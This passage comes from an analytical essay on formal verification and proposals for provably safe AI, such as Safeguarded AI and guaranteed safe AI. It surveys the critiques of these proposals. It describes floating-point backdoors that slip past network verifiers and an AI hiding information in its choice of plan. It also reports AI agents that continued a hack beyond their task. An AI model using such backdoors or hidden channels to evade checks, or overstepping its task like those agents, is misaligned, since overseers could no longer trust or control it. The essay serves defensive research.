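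Zombori and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid using a suspicious-looking weight of 10^17 by building up a similarly large number over many layers. With 50 layers, the average weight needed is only about 2.

This fault was in the verifier, much like a soundness bug in a proof checker. Exact arithmetic also gives 1, so a verifier without rounding errors could have found the backdoor. But an attacker can reverse the trick and design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic. The switch then changes only on a processor that adds the numbers in the wrong order. Even a perfect verifier for exact arithmetic would accept this network, because the theorem it proves is true. Researchers have since built classifiers that swap their two classes only in a particular computing environment. In these cases the fault is in the mathematical model of the computer, as it was in Bentley's proof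 of binary search.

### Possible repairs

Jia and Rinard reject the simplest repair, which is to prove robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary, because nobody has shown how much larger it would need to be, and an attacker who designs the network can magnify the errors. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier is not enough either, since the results apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

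A more practical method is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, far enough to allow for the running network's errors, so that the true result always lies inside the interval. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say that it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on ordinary processors. But switching the network to a faster algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate such a proof, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover. Zombori and colleagues also say that parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, in which case the proof has to cover every possible order.

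Another solution is to restrict the numbers in the network. Suppose all weights and values passed between layers are multiples of 0.1. Every product is then a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of products. If the rounding error is always less than 0.005, the program can recover the exact result by rounding each sum to the nearest 0.01, regardless of the order in which it added the products. For instance, if the computed sum is 0.3731, the exact sum must be 0.37.

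The extreme version allows only the weights 1 and −1. Three networks in the 2026 competition use such weights to recognise German traffic signs. The one with no other kinds of parameters classifies 81.5% of images correctly, compared with 96.5% for the better of the other two, although its input images are also smaller.

Zombori and colleagues suggest defending against their own attack by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel, and their difference is far larger than 1. This permanently disables the backdoor in about half of the cases. In one test where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the images. The network's accuracy did not change. The repair takes little effort, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

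The competition has had to deal with rounding too. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for finding a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Such proofs would help with faults like the one in MIPVerify, but not with an incorrect model of the processor.

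### Robustness and safety

These repairs reduce speed or accuracy, or limit changes of hardware, but they show that engineers can close the numerical gap. Even a proof that holds on every processor may establish little about safety, because local robustness requires only that small changes to an input leave the answer the same. A collision-avoidance network that always answered "clear of conflict" would meet this requirement for every input, but it would be extremely dangerous. Researchers can check a network's answers on test images against the correct ones, but nobody has supplied correct answers for the new inputs that a deployed system receives.

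The changes that a proof covers may also be much smaller than those that matter in practice. One set of competition problems covers movements of a robot's camera instead of altered pixels, but these movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another set concerns chatbots that must recognise when someone asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them. The proof covers a box around the numbers for some rewordings of a known question. It does not cover the language model, and the numbers for a new rewording may fall outside the box.

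The ACAS Xu properties are more useful, but they too concern only the network's outputs. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that an aircraft will avoid one would also require a mathematical description of how both aircraft move. Some competition problems include such a description. In one, a network controls a small drone, and the goal is to prove that the flight is stable. The proof models the drone with another neural network, trained to approximate the equations of a drone's motion in two dimensions, so the result applies to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

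## What do proposals for provably safe AI claim to prove?

Researchers have proposed two ways to prove that an AI system is safe, and not just that its neural network's outputs have some property. One is to replace the network with verified code and run that code only on hardware that checks the proof. The other is to add a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and prove a limit on the harm the system does in that model.

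### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put forward the first idea as a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A supplier delivers a program together with a proof that it satisfies a specification, much like Cohn's "proof deliverables", and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Their plan for AI goes roughly as follows:

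1. A neural network learns to do a task.
2. AI tools turn what it has learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by analysing how the network works inside.
3. People write the specification, with help from AI.
4. An AI system searches for a proof that the code satisfies it.
5. The hardware checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. They argue that networks are better at learning than other programs but have no special advantage once training is over, so code translated from a network should perform just as well. Their evidence for this is thin, because they cite basic tasks where older methods beat neural networks, such as filling in values between known data points, and translating a chatbot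 is much harder. They also concede that an AI system may need to be an AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

The checks would apply to far more than computers. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design, make and spread a virus. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the design program would produce only molecules provably safe for people, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would start without a proof of safety. They also suggest chips that work only in approved places, and chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut an AI system down by withholding them. If someone tampered with a chip, it would erase its secret keys.

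Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They derive that claim from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it.

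For a finite machine, the argument works even without Gödel. In principle, somebody could list every state the machine can reach, and if none of them is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety. But for a real computer the list would be impossibly long, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe even if nobody has a proof. They argue that people could not know it was safe, because a clever adversary can manipulate every other kind of evidence.

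The argument also applies only to a mathematical description of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro say that working out how far a real lock or chip can depart from its description is an unsolved problem. Yet they also write that breaking the rules would be "provably physically impossible", the sort of claim Fetzer objected to in 1988.

They are more modest about specifications. Nobody can yet state "don't harm humans" formally, so they would start with requirements that are easier to write down, such as "nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials."

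### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The second idea has wider support. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are 17 researchers, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components:

- a world model, which has to cover every future effect of the system that matters for safety
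- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and which society should ideally decide on collectively
- a verifier, which establishes how reliably the system satisfies the specification in the world model

The world model lets people try to prove things about the effects of a system's outputs, as well as about the outputs themselves.

The guarantee need not be a proof that nothing can go wrong. It can also be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit which becomes accurate as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

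| Component | A low grade | A middle grade | The top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges go by their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete statement of everything people might want in any situation |
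| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or higher. At grade 8, people can stop checking after a finite time and know how much is left unchecked. Grade 9 requires a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero.

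The grades are useful because a system can score well on one scale and badly on another. A system with a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect has a grade 9 verifier but only a grade 1 world model. Reporting only the verifier's grade makes the result sound much stronger than it is.

### Following one example through

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. The world model describes the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the people and objects nearby. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, together with a smaller set that a backup system has to obey. Dalrymple and colleagues give no figures, but a very simple case with made-up ones shows how the parts fit together:

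1. **The world model.** The car takes up to 0.5 seconds to react, and its brakes then reduce its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. Obstacles stand still. The sensors detect an obstacle at least 50 metres away in all but 1 in 100,000 cases.
2. **The specification.** For each obstacle, the probability of hitting it must be at most 1 in 10,000.
3. **The AI system.** A neural network chooses the speed, up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and brakes fully when the sensors detect an obstacle.
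4. **The verifier.** At speed v, the car needs 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 6) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres, and at lower speeds it is less. The car therefore always stops in time if the sensors work, and the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 100,000.

This meets the specification. If the network could choose 25 metres per second, the stopping distance would be 64.6 metres and the verifier would reject the system.

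If rain halves the car's braking deceleration, the car needs 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it can hit an obstacle that the sensors detect at 50 metres. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the brakes work as well as they do on a dry road.

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this by monitoring the world model's assumptions while the system runs. If the monitor finds signs that one of them is false, it disables the main controller. They point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so a backup has to take over. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and has a less demanding goal. In this example, it could assume that the brakes are only half as strong and drive at no more than 15 metres per second, which gives a stopping distance of 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres.

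The backup helps only if the monitor reacts early enough. If it detects the wet road only when an obstacle is 50 metres away, the car will be going too fast to stop in time. The paper therefore calls for monitors that act predictively. A monitor also has to measure the right things, since one that checks only for rain will miss spilled oil.

Human behaviour is harder to model than a car's brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the list includes a pedestrian stepping in front of the car at any moment, no useful speed can be proved safe, but if the list omits this, the guarantee does not cover it.

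The guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the world model itself. Suppose that a system provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If a controller makes ten decisions a second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps, this guarantees a probability of safety of at least 96.5% for one hour, but at least 42% for a day. The true probabilities could be much higher, because most errors in a model do not cause accidents. Since ε has to come from observation rather than proof, this kind of guarantee fits Barwise's description of a theorem plus evidence.

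### The gatekeeper

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to put the framework into practice, with David Dalrymple as its director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, compared it with the usual tests of AI models. Such a test estimates how often a model gives unsafe answers to a fixed set of questions. Dalrymple wanted people to deploy a system only if

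P(the system causes something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p% for every C in I

where I is an infinite family of starting conditions that the system might plausibly meet.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce this rule. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would search for the proof, and a verified proof checker would accept or reject it. The deployed system could still be a neural network, but one trained to be easy to verify.

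Dalrymple gave this sample specification:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The world model sets every unknown, such as the weather, to the same value in both cases. If a storm would have cut off a hospital's power anyway, the outage does not count against the AI system that runs the grid. The formula also has consequences that people might not want. It treats harm to one person and harm to a million as the same event, and it permits a system to allow harm that it could have prevented. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how many choices a short specification can contain.

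Dalrymple planned to demonstrate the method on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple's later revision of the thesis requires that scientists already broadly understand the process involved in a task, and that small differences at the start not make it unpredictable. These conditions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they select the cases in which a world model is most likely to work.

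The revision also relaxed the standard of proof by accepting grade 7 verifiers, which are certain to reach correct estimates only if they run forever. Dalrymple and colleagues had set grade 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee.

Beyond electricity grids, Dalrymple's ultimate aim for the programme was to persuade the world's AI developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, developers could rationally agree to this if the work took less than 15 years and the guarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

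### Four meanings of "provable"

These proposals use the language of proof for four different claims:

| Claim | What the proof is about | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software around an AI system | Ordinary code, such as a firewall or an operating-system kernel | Tegmark and Omohundro, as a first step; Safeguarded AI since 2026 |
| A limit on what a narrow AI system does | A controller inside a model of one domain, such as a grid | Dalrymple, in the original plan for Safeguarded AI; Dalrymple and colleagues, for the car |
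| A property of a network's weights | The network's outputs for a given range of inputs | Katz and colleagues, and the teams in the VNN-COMP competition |
| A guarantee about a general AI system in the open world | Everything that the system might do to people | Tegmark and Omohundro; Dalrymple and colleagues, as a long-term aim |

The claim about surrounding software is the closest to what verifiers have already done. Proving it requires no model of how the AI system thinks, because a correct firewall blocks forbidden traffic whoever sends it. But the claim doesn't cover what the AI system does with the access people have given it.

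Dalrymple planned to combine proofs about neural networks' weights with a world model. The original thesis also included an optional goal of eliminating rounding errors by turning each network into a program that calculates exactly the verified function. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid rounding errors by not deploying networks.

Most people who hear "provably safe AI" probably imagine a guarantee about general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to protect people from AI systems more intelligent than humans, but they are more cautious about how to do it. They discuss how difficult it would be to specify even that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on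 countless facts about the world, and a rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. They also say that their approach may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee, although Tegmark and Omohundro, who are among the paper's co-authors, had called provable safety the only path eight months earlier.

Success with one claim gives little support to the others. For example, verifying a firewall would not help anyone define harm formally.

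### How the programme changed

Safeguarded AI has since moved from proving limits on what AI systems do to verifying the software around them. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the programme would probably not have found a suitable team. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

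ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as electricity grids. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because companies had made high-risk models openly available by 2026. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, and this plan depended on the possibility that companies would restrict access to such models.

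Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware designs, starting with cybersecurity. It still has a budget of £59 million and will end in late 2027. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows that some of the theory projects have finished and others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. ARIA accepts applications for cybersecurity funding on a rolling basis but expects to support only a few.

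The new direction has a better record. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Professional testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

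The original idea has been tested much less. ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses, and it is now developing systems with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but the team has not yet produced a working AI system with a proved limit on harm. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, not because a gatekeeper had failed, so the programme has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim it was meant to demonstrate.

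Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex before co-writing the 2024 paper, has also turned to software. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Barrett is involved in &Truth, a company that plans to use Lean to prove AI-generated programs correct.

Ammann thinks that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people review both, for instance by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann admits that how much the AI agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, though the plan does not require anyone to trust them blindly.

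## Do the earlier disputes count against provably safe AI?

The earlier disputes count against promises to prove general AI safe in the open world, but they mostly support verifying the software around an AI system. Proved code in compilers and operating systems behaved as its theorems stated. The faults came from what people left out of a specification, a model or a proof, and they could leave out far more when verifying an AI system that acts in the world.

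Critics raise four main objections: nobody can fully specify harm, nobody can model the world well enough, proofs cover parts while harm comes from whole systems, and general verification is mathematically impossible. Two detailed critiques are Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment but does not claim that it will certainly work or remove every risk from AI.

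### Can anyone specify harm?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues mathematically that no specification of an ambiguous concept like harm can be complete. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and S the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once someone knows S. Young's result is that

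I(O; S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

But an incomplete specification can still prevent harm. Suppose that an AI system has eight equally likely actions, two of them harmful, and that a cautious rule forbids four, including both harmful ones:

1. A quarter of all the actions are harmful, which gives H(O) = 0.81 bits.
2. None of the four allowed actions is harmful, so no uncertainty remains about them. Half of the forbidden ones are harmful, which leaves 1 bit.
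3. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the rule removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty.

Young proposes this percentage as a measure of how well aligned a system is. The rule would score only 38%, yet it permits no harm. It does forbid two harmless actions.

Ammann defends guaranteed safe AI in much the same way. Engineers would list the conditions that a system must stay out of in one particular setting, with a generous margin, rather than try to write down human values. Young's own proposal is similar and also relies on specifications, though simple ones. Hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach, just as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current regardless of the software.

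A cautious rule works only if someone knows that it forbids every harmful action, which is much harder to know outside a narrow setting. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But to state precisely that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, they would need a description of every server it might contact. Ammann accepts this limit and does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open.

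The earlier disputes support the critics on this point. Experts left key installation out of the WPA2 model and resets out of VIPER's specification, and put a wrong constant into libcrux's, even though they were describing technical designs and published standards. There is no published standard for harm. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, adds that when there are many possible situations and limited samples, people will systematically miss rare states with very bad outcomes, and recommends concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly. The objection therefore defeats a guarantee against all harm, but not a guarantee against specific, listed harms.

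### Can anyone model the world well enough?

ARIA's programme thesis *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) predicted that people would eventually build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. Critics often test such hopes using the example of DNA synthesis, because Tegmark and Omohundro proposed synthesisers that would not run without a proof of safety.

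Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, said that this asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists have not identified much of the RNA in the human body, and predicting what a new molecule will do would require quantum chemistry. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single simplified cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

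Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more, rather than a precise prediction. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be perfectly accurate without being exact. For a virus, a checker could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and work out whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair works, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that carrying it out is too hard for now.

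This is a good answer to Dickson, because it requires a much smaller calculation than simulating a body. But it narrows "safe" to "unable to enter human cells". A DNA sequence might code for a toxin or a crop disease, and the proof would cover neither. As with WPA2, the specification could be too narrow even if the model were accurate.

Omohundro's simpler reply is that he and Tegmark never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. That is much more feasible, because it concerns only a controller and a list, and it is fairly close to what the seL4 team has proved about its kernel. It is also a much smaller claim than the 2023 paper's, which was about molecules provably safe for people, because no proof would cover the board's judgement of which sequences are safe.

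Omohundro also argues that engineers can prove things about a physical system without predicting its path. Take a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

E changes at the rate v × (ma + kx), where a is the acceleration. The spring's force makes ma equal to −kx, so this rate is zero and E stays constant. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. E serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in binary search, which can be proved to hold after every round without checking each one. But this kind of proof depends on finding a quantity that stays constant, or at least within limits, and nobody knows of one for human behaviour.

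Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that simple models can be enough. Its designers trained it in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it learned to play well. But nobody had proved a limit on how far the springs' behavior could differ from that of real rubber. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but a safety guarantee needs a model known to err on the side of caution.

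A valid proof also guarantees nothing for inputs that don't meet its conditions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes Lean-checked guarantees for software built around language models. One guarantee concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. It depends on a mathematical condition that held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial questions.

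Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world will cover short periods at best. Ammann answers that short periods may be enough if a reliable backup is available. For the self-driving car, a checker would only have to prove that the backup could still stop the car in time after the next two decisions, not that a whole journey is safe.

The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about all physical systems. Omohundro points out that people rely on about five million bridges, which engineers design with approximate models and well-tested rules. But those rules come from long experience, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people. Like Dalrymple, Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI mainly for predictable processes that scientists already understand. That limit excludes many of the situations that worry people most.

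### Do proofs about parts protect the whole?

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They proved nothing about the parachute, the terrain or the transistors in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in distributed systems, where few of the reported bugs were in the protocols.

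Verifying every part would not be enough either. Suppose 100 AI systems each control a battery charger, and each is proven to keep its charger's draw to at most 50 kilowatts. The chargers share a line that can carry 4,000 kilowatts. Every system meets its specification, but together the chargers can draw 5,000. If someone notices this and lowers each limit to 40 kilowatts, the proofs about the individual systems can be combined to prove that the total stays within the line's capacity. Maurer argued in 1979 that proofs about subroutines can be combined in the same way. This works as long as the specifications cover the ways in which the parts affect each other.

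Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many serious harms will come from unforeseen interactions between AI systems, people and institutions, such as competition or feedback. One of Großmann's examples is a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The AI agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned that its peers were doing it and that they should continue. A specification written for one agent at a time could easily leave out this kind of influence.

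Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the DNA synthesiser on the bench is the one the proof describes. The concern is realistic, because VIPER's manufacturers apparently worked from different documents from the ones Cohn was verifying. Users of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. This would make it hard to swap one system for another, but buyers would have to trust the hardware.

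A clever AI system could also hide something harmful in a solution that meets its specification. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, the system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information, because 2^10 is 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give it or refuse. For many tasks, uniqueness would require an added rule such as "choose the cheapest plan". Proving that no cheaper plan exists can be far harder than checking that a given plan is safe, so Ammann also suggests just limiting the number of choices.

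Dickson is right that a proof about software does not prove that a mission will succeed, and the earlier disputes support this point. But verified components can stop attacks that go through them, as seL4 did in DARPA's vehicles.

### Is general verification impossible?

Several recent papers prove that no general method can decide whether an AI system is safe. Many of them adapt an argument that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Suppose that a verifier V correctly labels every program "safe" or "unsafe". Someone could then write a program M that runs V on M's own code:

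1. If V labels M safe, M does something unsafe.
2. If V labels M unsafe, M does nothing, which is safe.

V is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no such program can exist for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

These theorems also apply to compilers and operating-system kernels, yet people verified CompCert and seL4. The theorems rule out a method that works for every program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress that the key word is "arbitrary". In the version published the following year, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they recommend building AI systems from parts and operations already proved aligned. A proof checker also avoids the undecidability problem, because it does not have to decide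 whether every program is safe. It accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) describes this trade-off in terms of three goals. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that no verifier can achieve all three over an unlimited range of inputs, but that a verifier can achieve any two. For safety, completeness is the natural goal to give up, although people then cannot use some systems that would have been harmless.

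Part of Agarwal's argument is about testing rather than proof. The main example is a program that outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. But a verifier that reads the program can compare the threshold with 0.05. Proofs also work from the program's text, which is how a short argument about binary search covers every possible list.

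Agarwal also notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to language models with a fixed context length and limited numerical precision. Verifying them is still a serious practical problem because the time needed can grow enormously with a network's size. The best tools can settle most competition problems, but on networks much smaller than language models.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is safe. An AGI can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A program can be written to ask the system whether the program itself will stop, then run forever if the answer is yes and stop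 at once otherwise. A safe system cannot answer yes, because the answer would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system cannot give that answer, so it is not an AGI.

The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with harm, because a system that answers "don't know" to a puzzle about itself is not dangerous. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases and may not hold under less strict definitions of safety.

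AI systems that rewrite themselves are a harder case. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to its own code. According to the paper, engineers could work around this by permitting only certain kinds of change, or by stopping the system after each change until the new version passes a check. Gumbau Mezquita regards these as sacrifices because they make the system slower or less general and prevent it from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The sacrifices are real, but people already accept similar ones when they certify a new version of an aircraft's software.

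Limits on time and memory also help. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that safety is decidable by simulation for an agent with such limits, though the simulation usually takes far too much computation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that checking can be efficient if it covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), however, argues that the barriers remain even if people tolerate a small error. Großmann cites several results of this kind but points out that they describe worst cases, so they do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

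Melo and colleagues give a design that needs no proof about a network's weights. A separate judge program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends a fixed output that the judge accepts. Every output the system sends therefore passes the judge's check, whatever the network does. The judge can check an output only after the network has finished producing it, so an agent that runs a model in a loop needs a limit on the number of steps.

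Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about. Omohundro agrees that proofs about such weights are unlikely to be practical, and relies instead on a gatekeeper, which works much like the judge but checks a proof of each solution. So the impossibility theorems do not rule out systems designed for verification. But Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge, which raises the problem of specifying harm again.

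### What do cheap proofs change?

Omohundro thinks that powerful AI makes proof more necessary, because capable adversaries will find the flaws in any complex system without a proof. His view gained support in 2026, when AI helped people find faults in Lean's runtime, several proof checkers and unproved parts of seL4. But an adversary can also search for false assumptions, as Jia and Rinard did when they used rounding errors to defeat a verified network. Omohundro accepts that a very capable AI system would probably look for flaws even in the physics that people's models rely on.

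He also expected AI to make proofs cheap, and he was right. When Ammann wrote the reply to critics, the evidence was that AI had gone from solving 26% of a set of formal mathematics problems to solving 63% in a year. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean followed the next day. AI can also write long proofs about software, as the $467 verification of a cryptographic library showed.

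Cheap proofs do not help equally with all four objections:

| Objection | What cheap proofs change |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fully specify harm | Very little, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property |
| Nobody can model the world well enough | They make detailed models easier to use, but cannot show that a model is accurate |
| Proofs cover only parts | A lot for software, because engineers can afford to verify more of the interface code and runtimes where earlier faults appeared |
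| General verification is impossible | Nothing in the theorems, but many more individual systems can come with proofs |

Dickson foresaw much of this in 2024. He agreed that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but thought that modelling and specification were harder, and that AI capable of transforming them would arrive too late. Ammann is more hopeful that AI assistants can help experts with both in time. Such an assistant might well notice that a version of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly allows zero. But no kernel can confirm that the assistant has found every mistake of this kind, and people will have more specifications to review as proofs become easier to produce.

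Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit code at some tasks, so companies will keep using it for them. Building AI only as a tool that answers questions would not help much either, because someone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. A gatekeeper could control that agent's actions, but only where the agent's owner has to use one.

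### Adding up the risks

A simple sum shows how much can depend on things outside a proof. Suppose that a proof limits the probability that an AI system causes harm to b. Then

P(harm) ≤ b + P(the specification omits the harm) + P(the world model is wrong) + P(the artifact differs from the model) + P(the checker errs)

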